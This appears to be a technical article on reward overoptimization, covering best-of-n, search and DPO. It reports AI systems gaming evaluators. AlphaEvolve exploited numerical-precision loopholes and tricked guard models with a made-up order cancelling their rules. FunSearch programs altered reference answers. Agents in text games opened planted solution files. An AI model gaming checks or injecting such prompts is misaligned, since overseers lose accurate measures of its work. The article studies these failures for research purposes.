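The table compares this noisy evaluator with one that is exact except for a single flaw. Under the second evaluator, one answer in 10,000 is an exploit, with a proxy score of 10 and a true score of −3.

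| Samples *n* | Perfect evaluator: true score | Noisy evaluator: proxy score | Noisy evaluator: true score | One rare flaw: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −0.48 |

With the noisy evaluator, half of the selection is wasted on noise, but the true score still rises with every extra sample. With the evaluator that has a rare flaw, selection is nearly perfect for the first hundred samples, but the true score peaks at around 500, and by 10,000 the selected answers are worse than a single random draw. A developer who tested only small values of *n* would prefer the flawed evaluator to the noisy one.

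### A reward model in place of people

Measuring this decline takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

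They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising, a pattern they call overoptimization. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

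where α and β take different values for the two methods. In each curve, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β, so halving β doubles both. They chose this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it on samples up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still held.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so a policy could be optimised further against them before its gold score fell. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

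Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Samples *n* | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
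| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer stopped being selected somewhere between 10 and 30 samples. The gold model, however, rated the pothole slightly above the sponge. A single question is noisier than the averages behind the fitted curves, but the example also shows that the gold score is itself a model's estimate. Errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, or that people made when they labelled its training data, do not show up in these experiments.

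### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the original policy than best-of-n to reach a similar result. At equal KL divergence, it had improved the gold score less and also overoptimized less. The divergence of best-of-n grows with ln *n*, because each answer is sampled from the original policy. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the last step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

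When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores but peaked at a higher gold score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, partly because some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot.

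Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, at a given KL divergence, this penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

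### Where to stop

If the true score rises to one peak and then falls, a developer could in principle stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues work out when to expect such a curve. Let *r*(*u*) be the true score of an answer at percentile *u* of the proxy score. The expected true score of best-of-n and its rate of change with *n* are

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du \qquad\qquad f'(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

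The factor 1 + *n* ln *u* is negative below the percentile *e*^(−1/*n*) and positive above it, so raising *n* moves weight from percentiles below that line to those above it. The line is at the 94th percentile for *n* = 16 and the 99.9th for *n* = 1,000. At large *n*, the effect on the true score depends on whether that score is still rising at the very top of the proxy's range.

Khalaf and colleagues state that *f* either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, for any bounded true score. That is too general. Suppose the true score is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. Then

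$$f(n) = 0.9^n - 0.5^n + 0.999^n - 0.99^n$$

which is 0.63 at *n* = 3, 0.27 at *n* = 25 and 0.70 at *n* = 250. The single turning point is guaranteed if *r*(*u*) itself turns only once. That is plausible for an evaluator that is reliable over most of its range and fails at the top, but an evaluator with several separate flaws may not satisfy it.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the *n* at which *f*′ is zero. It needs a one-time sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, so a developer must have some access to the true score, perhaps through a more expensive judge. They tested it with small proxy reward models on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using a gold model to supply the true scores. Where the true score rose and then fell as *n* increased, HedgeTune found the peak. When a proxy always disagreed with the gold model, the best policy was the original one without selection.

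They also tuned a softer rule that picks among the *n* answers at random, with probability proportional to *e*^(λ × proxy score), instead of always taking the top one. In a test where the proxy misranked only its top 5% of answers, the tuned rule scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once *n* reached about 50.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate the stopping point without any true scores. They treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Let the proxy scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w, both normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

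$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, a one-point lead in average score for correct answers lasts until about *n* = 7, and a two-point lead lasts until about *n* = 3,000. A modest improvement in the evaluator's average judgement can therefore make a much larger *n* safe, provided the scores are close to normal.

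To see whether this situation is common, they scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics and coding. Correct answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had a wider spread of scores. Their stopping rule fits two normal curves to the scores seen so far and assumes the curve with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. They tested it with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model for which declines in accuracy were especially frequent. On the datasets where accuracy fell at large *n*, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising, stopping early saved samples but did not improve accuracy.

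### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, but found no formula for its effect as clean as the one for proxy size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. Suppose the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy chooses without regard to quality. A policy whose KL divergence from the starting policy is at most *K* nats can then raise the average true score by at most σ√(2*K*).

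The data impose a separate limit. A set of *M* comparisons mentions at most 2*M* different answers, and tells the evaluator nothing about the rest, so no policy can expect to do better than the best of those 2*M*. Only a fraction φ of them may be usable answers to the question at hand. Putting the limits together gives

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2\varphi M)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this bound. They advise setting the KL budget near ln(φ*M*). With 300,000 comparisons, of which 1% are relevant to a typical question, that is about 8 nats, or roughly best-of-8,000. Ten times as much data would raise the budget by only 2.3 nats. However, the fraction φ is a simplification, and a developer would have to guess it.

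In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold model. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and measured best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They recorded each proxy's highest gold score at any *n*. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*.

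So the gains clearly grow very slowly with data, but the results from this proxy don't show whether the square root belongs in the formula. For the larger proxies, √(ln *M*) fit better than ln *M* by a small, statistically significant margin when the labels had no noise. Aouad and colleagues tested selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, and leave full policy training to later work. Their bound levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall, so it limits how much a policy can gain but doesn't predict how much it loses from optimizing too far. Ensembles of reward models and pessimistic scoring can reduce that loss.

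### Repeated selection

The factor-of-*n* limit applies to one selection from one policy. Suppose a developer runs best-of-16, trains the policy until it produces the winning answers directly, and then runs best-of-16 on the new policy. Each of the 16 new draws is as good as the best of 16 old ones, so the winner is as good as the best of 256 old ones. Sessa and colleagues state the general rule that *k* rounds of best-of-*n* are equivalent to one round of best-of-*n*ᵏ.

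For the exploit that begins at one answer in 10,000, and assuming each round of training copies the winners perfectly:

| Rounds of best-of-16 | Answers drawn per question, in total | Equivalent single *n* | Exploit's share of the winning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 32 | 256 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 48 | 4,096 | 34% |
| 4 | 64 | 65,536 | 99.9% |

Four rounds of best-of-16 selection draw 64 answers per question in total, but they raise the exploit's share as much as a single selection from 65,536 answers. This is because each round multiplies the share by up to 16, and the next round starts from the larger share.

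The developer still has to sample the exploit before training can copy it. A first round of 1,000 questions has about an 80% chance of including the exploit at least once, but the chance is only 1.6% for an exploit that appears in one in a million samples.

Sessa and colleagues tested repeated best-of-*n* selection on a summarisation task. When they trained the policy towards a single round of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 selection, the reward soon reached a ceiling, which was lower for smaller *n*. Repeated rounds with *n* = 2 or 4 kept raising the reward beyond the point where the single rounds had levelled off. The scores came from the reward model that the policy was optimising, so they show how far repeated selection can raise that reward, but not whether the summaries improved. Google used a version of the method with *n* = 2 to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 models.

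Ordinary reinforcement learning builds on its own results in the same way. Wahi argues that training, unlike selection, can take a behaviour that was too rare to sample and make it common in practice for every later question. On this view, training doesn't make impossible answers possible, since a language model normally gives every possible text some probability.

A model's outputs can come to exploit an evaluator without any change to the model's weights. In a deployed system that Wahi describes, an automatic prompt revision raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt made the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The explanations were about defects, and the model's precision at identifying those defects did not improve.

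A policy trained against a language-model judge can get much worse after its peak. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge picked one, and the update moved the policy towards the chosen story, which amounts to a long series of best-of-2 selections. A larger judge, trained on readers' votes from Reddit, gave the gold ratings, on a scale like the one used for chess players. One policy with 4 billion parameters reached a gold rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460.

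The judge in that run reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges of this kind agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons with those that reasoned first. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the written reasoning may not explain the difference. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of stories was a poor guide to how well a judge would hold up against a changing policy, as it was for the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

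A developer can also collect labels repeatedly. Gao and colleagues consider a policy that covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new proxy trained on fresh labels before each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by β*d* ln *k* than with a single stage. Fresh labels would reduce the loss that grows with distance, but not the part of α lost to ordinary noise, and the gain from each extra stage shrinks as *k* grows. They did not test this prediction.

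## What does step-by-step search at inference time add?

Best-of-n selection scores only finished answers, while step-by-step search scores unfinished work and uses those scores to decide what the model should try next. The model's weights stay fixed with both methods.

*Beam search* is the simplest of these methods. The program keeps a few partial answers, generates several continuations of each with the model, scores all the results and keeps the best few, whose number is called the beam width. *Tree search* also stores the branches it set aside and can return to them. It often uses a value model, a network that estimates from a partial answer how good the finished one is likely to be. *Evolutionary program search* runs and scores a population of whole programs, and a language model rewrites the better ones. An agent can do something similar by itself if it reads its score, revises its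 work and submits again.

In best-of-n, a reward model only picks among answers that already exist. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points out that in a search, the reward model also affects which answers the language model writes.

### An exploit in five steps

Suppose an exploit takes five choices in a row, and the policy makes each one with probability 0.1. A complete sample contains all five with probability 0.1⁵, so finding the exploit takes 100,000 independent samples on average.

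Suppose the evaluator raises the score after each of the five choices. The program can draw continuations until one scores higher, keep it, and move on to the next choice. Each choice takes 10 draws on average, so the whole exploit takes about 50. For *k* choices of probability *p*, the average number of draws falls from 1/*pᵏ* to *k*/*p*.

The saving depends on how often partial work earns credit. With the same five choices:

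| When the evaluator gives credit | Average number of scored candidates |
|---|---|
| After every choice | 50 |
| After the second, fourth and fifth | 210 |
| After the second and fifth | 1,100 |
| After the fourth and fifth | 10,010 |
| Only after the fifth | 100,000 |

A beam search usually draws a fixed number of candidates per step. With ten draws and a beam width of 1, it finds the right choice at each step 65% of the time and completes the exploit 12% of the time. That makes the exploit about 11,700 times as common as in single samples, using 50 candidates. Best-of-50 could make it at most 50 times as common. The gains compound as in repeated rounds of best-of-n, but within one answer and without training.

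If partial work earns no credit, the program must choose at random among the ten continuations at each of the first four steps. Drawing ten continuations helps only at the last step, so the search completes the exploit about once in 15,000 attempts. Best-of-50 would find it about once in 2,000.

Scoring partial work can also make an exploit harder to find. If the first of the exploit's five choices scores lower than the ordinary alternatives, the program keeps it only when all ten draws are that choice, which has a probability of one in 10 billion. A single unscored sample would make that choice one time in ten.

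### The empty translation

Machine translation provides a clear case of an exploit that step-by-step search missed. A translation model gives every possible translation a probability, and the program looks for the most probable one. The model's own probability is therefore the proxy score. Its logarithm is a sum over the tokens of the translation:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log P(y_j \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

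Every term in the score is negative, so the score of a partial translation can only fall as it gets longer. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used this fact in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* to build an exact search. It starts with the score of the translation that beam search found, then searches the alternatives, abandoning a branch once its score drops below that of the best complete translation so far. It is slow, but it always finds the translation with the highest score.

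They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to translate into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model gave its highest score to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

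The empty translation takes only one choice, ending the sentence immediately. Suppose the model gives that choice a probability of one in 10,000. A good translation of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of about one in 44,000, so the empty translation is more probable. But a beam search of width 10 compares options at the first step, before the later tokens have lowered the long translation's probability. At least ten first words are likelier than stopping, so the program drops the empty translation and never reconsiders it.

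Widening the beam made the search miss the top-scoring translation less often, but it lowered the BLEU score because the translations became too short. Even at a width of 100, the search missed the top-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences. The useful systems of the time therefore depended on a search that often failed to find the translation they scored highest.

Stahlberg and Byrne also tried to close the loophole. When they required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the top-scoring ones were still only 30% to 50% as long. Dividing the score by the translation's length fixed this. On the 48.3% of sentences where they ran this test, exact search with the correction scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search without it.

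This flaw does not appear in every language task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce the right grammatical form of a word, and found that the empty string was almost never the most probable output. This fits the arithmetic above, since a single word loses much less probability to its length than a sentence does.

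### A reward model for every step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, such as a line of working in a mathematics problem, so a search can discard a bad partial solution early. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, first trained one on a public set of human ratings, but it was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n. They suspect this was because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that set, while their own model was a version of Google's PaLM 2.

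They then trained a process reward model on solutions from their own base model. They sampled several completions from each step of a solution and used the share that reached the right answer as the step's target score. This reward model is a value model in the sense above, because it estimates how likely the base model is to reach the right answer from a given step.

On easier mathematics questions, which the base model often solved unaided, beam search against this reward model over-optimised as the budget grew from 4 to 256 generated solutions, but best-of-n did not. Snell and colleagues think that the stronger search amplified spurious features of the reward model. A search has more to lose on these questions when it moves away from the base model's usual answers. On hard questions, those answers are mostly wrong, so a search can gain more than it loses even with the same flaws in the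 reward model.

The value model also learned from steps the base model normally writes. A search picks out the unusual partial answers that score highest, and the value model's estimates are least tested on these. Ross and colleagues' driver had a similar problem on stretches of road the expert never visited.

Beam search also repeats the winner's curse at every step. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on how many candidates a step should compare. They assume one right continuation among *n* − 1 wrong ones, a quality gap Δ between them, and random scoring errors with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong continuation gets a lucky bonus of about σ√(2 ln(*n* − 1)). Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives

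$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the gap is as large as a typical error, the limit is between two and three candidates. It is about 8 if the gap is twice the typical error and 91 if it is three times the typical error.

The study tested beam widths of 1 to 4 with three open models on 5,975 reasoning questions. At width *k*, the search kept *k* partial answers and drew *k* continuations of each. It scored the steps either by the model's confidence in its own text or with a trained process reward model.

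| Model | Change in accuracy from width 1 to 4, scored by own confidence | Change, scored by process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The better scorer clearly made wider search useful, but the formula is less convincing as an explanation of the losses. Under the formula, the right continuation is still more likely to get the top score than any single wrong one, so taking the top score always beats picking at random. Random errors of equal size can therefore shrink the gain from search but can't make it worse than a single draw. A real decline requires errors that favour wrong steps, such as high confidence in fluent text regardless of its content. Part of the decline may also be chance, since Llama's standard error at width 4 was 3.4 points over three runs.

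A reward model can also cause problems by underrating a good answer, because beam search can't return to that answer after dropping its opening steps. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical study, uses separate terms for the reward model's error on the best response and its general estimation error.

### Programs that rewrite programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects by evolving the code that looks for them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model rewrites some of the better programs. An evaluator then runs each new program for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and scores it by the quality of the best object it finds. Later programs start from the best object so far. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution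 in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

Graded scores helped the search find legitimate solutions. One problem asked for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful than a natural alternative, counting the cylinders that touch. As in the five-step example, a near miss earns credit and the next program can improve on it.

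Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up. For example, some evaluators checked a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, at only a limited number of points. Terence Tao, a mathematician who took part in the study, gives another example in *math discovery at scale* (2025). The team asked AlphaEvolve for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The evaluator counted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same spot, where the differences between distances were too small for the evaluator to detect.

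Tao says that designing an evaluator without such holes takes a lot of human effort. His remedies are exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible rounding error, and scoring by the worst case when a measurement is uncertain. For a problem that asks for the largest sofa that can slide round a corner in a corridor, the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move, not just at the moments the program listed. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02% of the known best sofa.

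The evaluator can also contain language models. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify hidden functions and could pay to question a cheap model that had the answer and instructions never to reveal it. After a while, the programs found ways of asking that made the model repeat the function, and the best programs were then the ones that triggered this fastest. The researchers restricted the replies to yes or no, which stopped the leak, but the cheap model often answered wrongly.

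In a second game, an exploit developed in small steps. Three guards, played by cheap models with different rules about lying, guarded three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the cheap models made mistakes on its convoluted questions.

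| What the program's question relied on | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Correct but convoluted logic | $83 |
| The same logic in clearer words | $93, then $94 |
| A plain request to check a fact | $96 |
| A request to answer as the truthful guard | $98 |
| A made-up system error | $103 |
| A made-up order cancelling the guards' rules | $110 |

Each change raised the score a little, so the search could build on it. If the evaluator had passed only perfect strategies, every version before the last would have scored the same as a useless one.

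The idea for the attack came from the language model inside AlphaEvolve, not from the search. After the honest rewordings stopped making progress, the model wrote that it should stop playing by the rules of the puzzle and attack the simulation. It had presumably learned about such attacks in training. The search then used the scores to select the wordings that worked. In the translation case, by contrast, exact search found the empty output from the scores alone. Nothing had proposed it as a trick, and ordinary decoding never produced it.

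### Firsthand accounts

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from researchers, 16 of them newly documented. The cases were chosen for being surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often searches exploit their evaluators, but several accounts describe the mechanism in detail.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, also evolved code by running and scoring it. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, lists programs that altered their input arguments, returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or returned vectors with identical entries to trigger an edge case. One located the reference answer in memory and changed it to make the task easier. Novikov suspects that evolving code is more prone to such exploits than evolving more restricted objects, because running code can reach the evaluator itself.

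Rainbow Teaming used evolutionary search to find prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe replies, so that developers could fix the weaknesses. A classifier scored each reply by the probability that it was unsafe. The search found prompts that worked on the chatbot, but it also found prompts that made the classifier call safe replies unsafe, and these filled up the collection of saved prompts. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares two replies, which was harder to exploit. A comparison gives a search fewer small improvements to follow than a smoothly rising score does. This may be why the change helped, but the account includes no test of this.

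In ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle needed. The system tried to fill an archive with every combination of skills. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the writer added comments that listed skills the code did not use, and the labeller copied them into its labels. Mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive. Showing the labeller only the code fixed this.

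A stronger search can uncover exploits that weaker ones missed for years. In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with an extra reward, derived from a language model, for making progress in the game. It reached an unprecedented 40% success rate, largely by eating a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then changed appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, and the task's check accepted it. Training changed this agent's weights, but the researchers explain the result in terms of search. They speculate that the extra reward led the agent deeper into the game, to rare mechanics that earlier agents never encountered.

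### Agents that remember what worked

An agent that plays a game repeatedly can continue its search from one attempt to the next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of 21 text games in which the agent can access a file system containing planted exploits, such as a solution file or source code with a bug. Software records whether the agent uses one.

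Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, the number of guesses allowed fell from six to two as difficulty rose. Each model played ten games per level of each puzzle, 750 games in all. For most models and puzzles, the share of games with an exploit rose steadily with difficulty. Telling the models not to hack lowered the rate for every model, but not to zero.

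Much of this involved little search. In one hard Wordle game, the model opened the source code before making a guess and noticed that the game pads short guesses with letters from the secret word. It had received no score by then, so the exploit depended more on the model's ability to read code and willingness to use what it found than on feedback. In a larger comparison of twelve models given the same files, the share of runs in which a model opened the solution file ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

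Feedback may matter more over several games. Roth and colleagues ran each model 20 times on ten games of Wordle in a row, with a full memory of earlier games. Two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never used the solution file. The other three often played several games before they found it, and almost always kept using it after the first time.

Memory would produce the repetition that Roth and colleagues take as a sign of deliberate exploitation, even in a model with no strong inclination to cheat. Finding the file the first time takes several choices, such as listing the folders, guessing which one matters and opening the file. Afterwards the agent's context contains the location and a record that the exploit worked, so the next game takes only one choice. The delay before the first exploit isn't evidence of learning either. If an agent had a constant 10% chance per game of finding the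 file, 35% of its ten-game runs would contain no exploit, and in the rest the first exploit would come at scattered points.

Another experiment varied how hard the solution file was to find. In the easiest version the prompt gave its location, and in the hardest the file was encrypted and placed among many decoys. The better hidden the file, the less often models used it. Qwen and Kimi used it in every game when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to look for it. They may have been poor at searching, or they may have taken the mention in the prompt as permission. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that reading the file counts as an exploit even if the agent was only curious. The usual prompts did not forbid reading it.

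Because the weights never change, an experimenter could separate these influences fairly easily by comparing three groups of agents. The first would keep its full memory, the second would have its memory cleared after every game, and the third would keep its memory but not be told whether it had won. Exploits equally common in all three groups would reflect what the model already tended to do.

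## Does a fixed dataset keep a model away from evaluator flaws?

Reinforcement learning, best-of-n selection and search all keep using the evaluator to score new outputs, while training on a fixed dataset uses it only once, to label the examples. Suppose two judges give the same verdict on all 1,000 collected answers, but one of them also accepts the bare phrase "Thought process:", which is not among those answers. The loss has no term for the phrase, so training on either judge's labels produces the same model. In reinforcement learning, the two judges would produce the same model only as long as the policy never wrote the phrase.

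A fixed dataset protects a model from evaluator flaws only if its labels are correct and nobody queries the evaluator, or a model trained to imitate it, about anything outside the dataset. Even then, training can move the model towards outputs that are not in the dataset.

### Errors already in the labels

For a single question, the loss is smallest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the examples. If cheating solutions that passed a weak test suite make up 1.2% of the examples, the best fit is a model that cheats 1.2% of the time. The model learns these cheats, but training doesn't search for more like them.

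Even a small share of bad examples can matter later, since Khalifa and colleagues found that about this much contamination was enough for reinforcement learning to amplify. Some errors are also spread too thinly to count as bad examples. If labelers slightly prefer longer answers, nearly every comparison between a long answer and a short one carries a little of that bias.

### Overoptimization without an evaluator

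In much of this labelling, a person compares two answers to a question and marks the better one. Developers can train a reward model on these comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

It starts from the policy that would be best if the reward *r* were known and the policy paid a penalty of τ times its KL divergence from a starting policy π_ref:

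$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula for the entropy bonus with the starting policy built in. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

so any policy implies a reward. The usual model of human choice says that a person prefers *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ with probability σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). In that difference the *Z* terms cancel, and DPO minimises

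$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right)$$

The sum runs over a fixed list of comparisons. The policy generates nothing during training, and no evaluator scores anything.

Overoptimization still occurs when a model trains on a fixed dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved further from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL penalty peaked after a quarter of the data, so they began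 to decline before the model had seen any comparison twice.

Gao and colleagues had fitted the curve *d*(α − β ln *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, to reinforcement learning against a reward model. The same curve described these win rates. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the data don't show which form is right. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, overoptimized less, and with IPO its win rate declined little or not at all.

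Rafailov and colleagues found that answer length explained more of a policy's implied reward in smaller models and under tighter KL limits. They suggest that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from the simplest feature it can find. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length was only part of the problem. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a policy predicted the recorded preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of its answers.

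These figures are dated, since they come from 2023 models with GPT-4 as the judge, but the problem persists. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, treat overoptimization as a well-known failure of DPO and warn that the loss on held-out comparisons is an unreliable signal for when to stop training.

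### Answers that nobody compared

A policy can get worse even with no evaluator to mislead it, partly because the comparisons leave a great deal undecided. Suppose a policy gives answer A 1% of the time, B 90% and C 9%, and the dataset compares only A and B, always in favour of A. With a separate logit for each answer, every DPO step raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount, while C's logit stays fixed. At first B loses more probability than A gains, and the rest goes to C. When A and B become equally likely, at about 34% each, C has risen to 32%. If training continues, A eventually takes over, but if it stops at this point, the policy gives C about a third of the time, even though the dataset never compares C with anything.

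Contradictory labels make it even harder for a fixed dataset to keep a policy close to the answers it contains. Rafailov and colleagues consider a dataset in which A beats B once and B beats A once. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that splits its answers evenly between them has the same loss as one that gives a third answer, C, almost every time and is otherwise equally likely to give A or B. They also trained a small neural network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all lowered the probability of both sequences and moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

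Unlike in reward hacking, C doesn't gain because something overrates it, and it may be a good answer. The risk is greater when the policy's parameters are shared across answers, because the unjudged answers that gain most will then tend to resemble the preferred ones. If the preferred answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones, for example, a policy can end up writing answers longer than any in the dataset.

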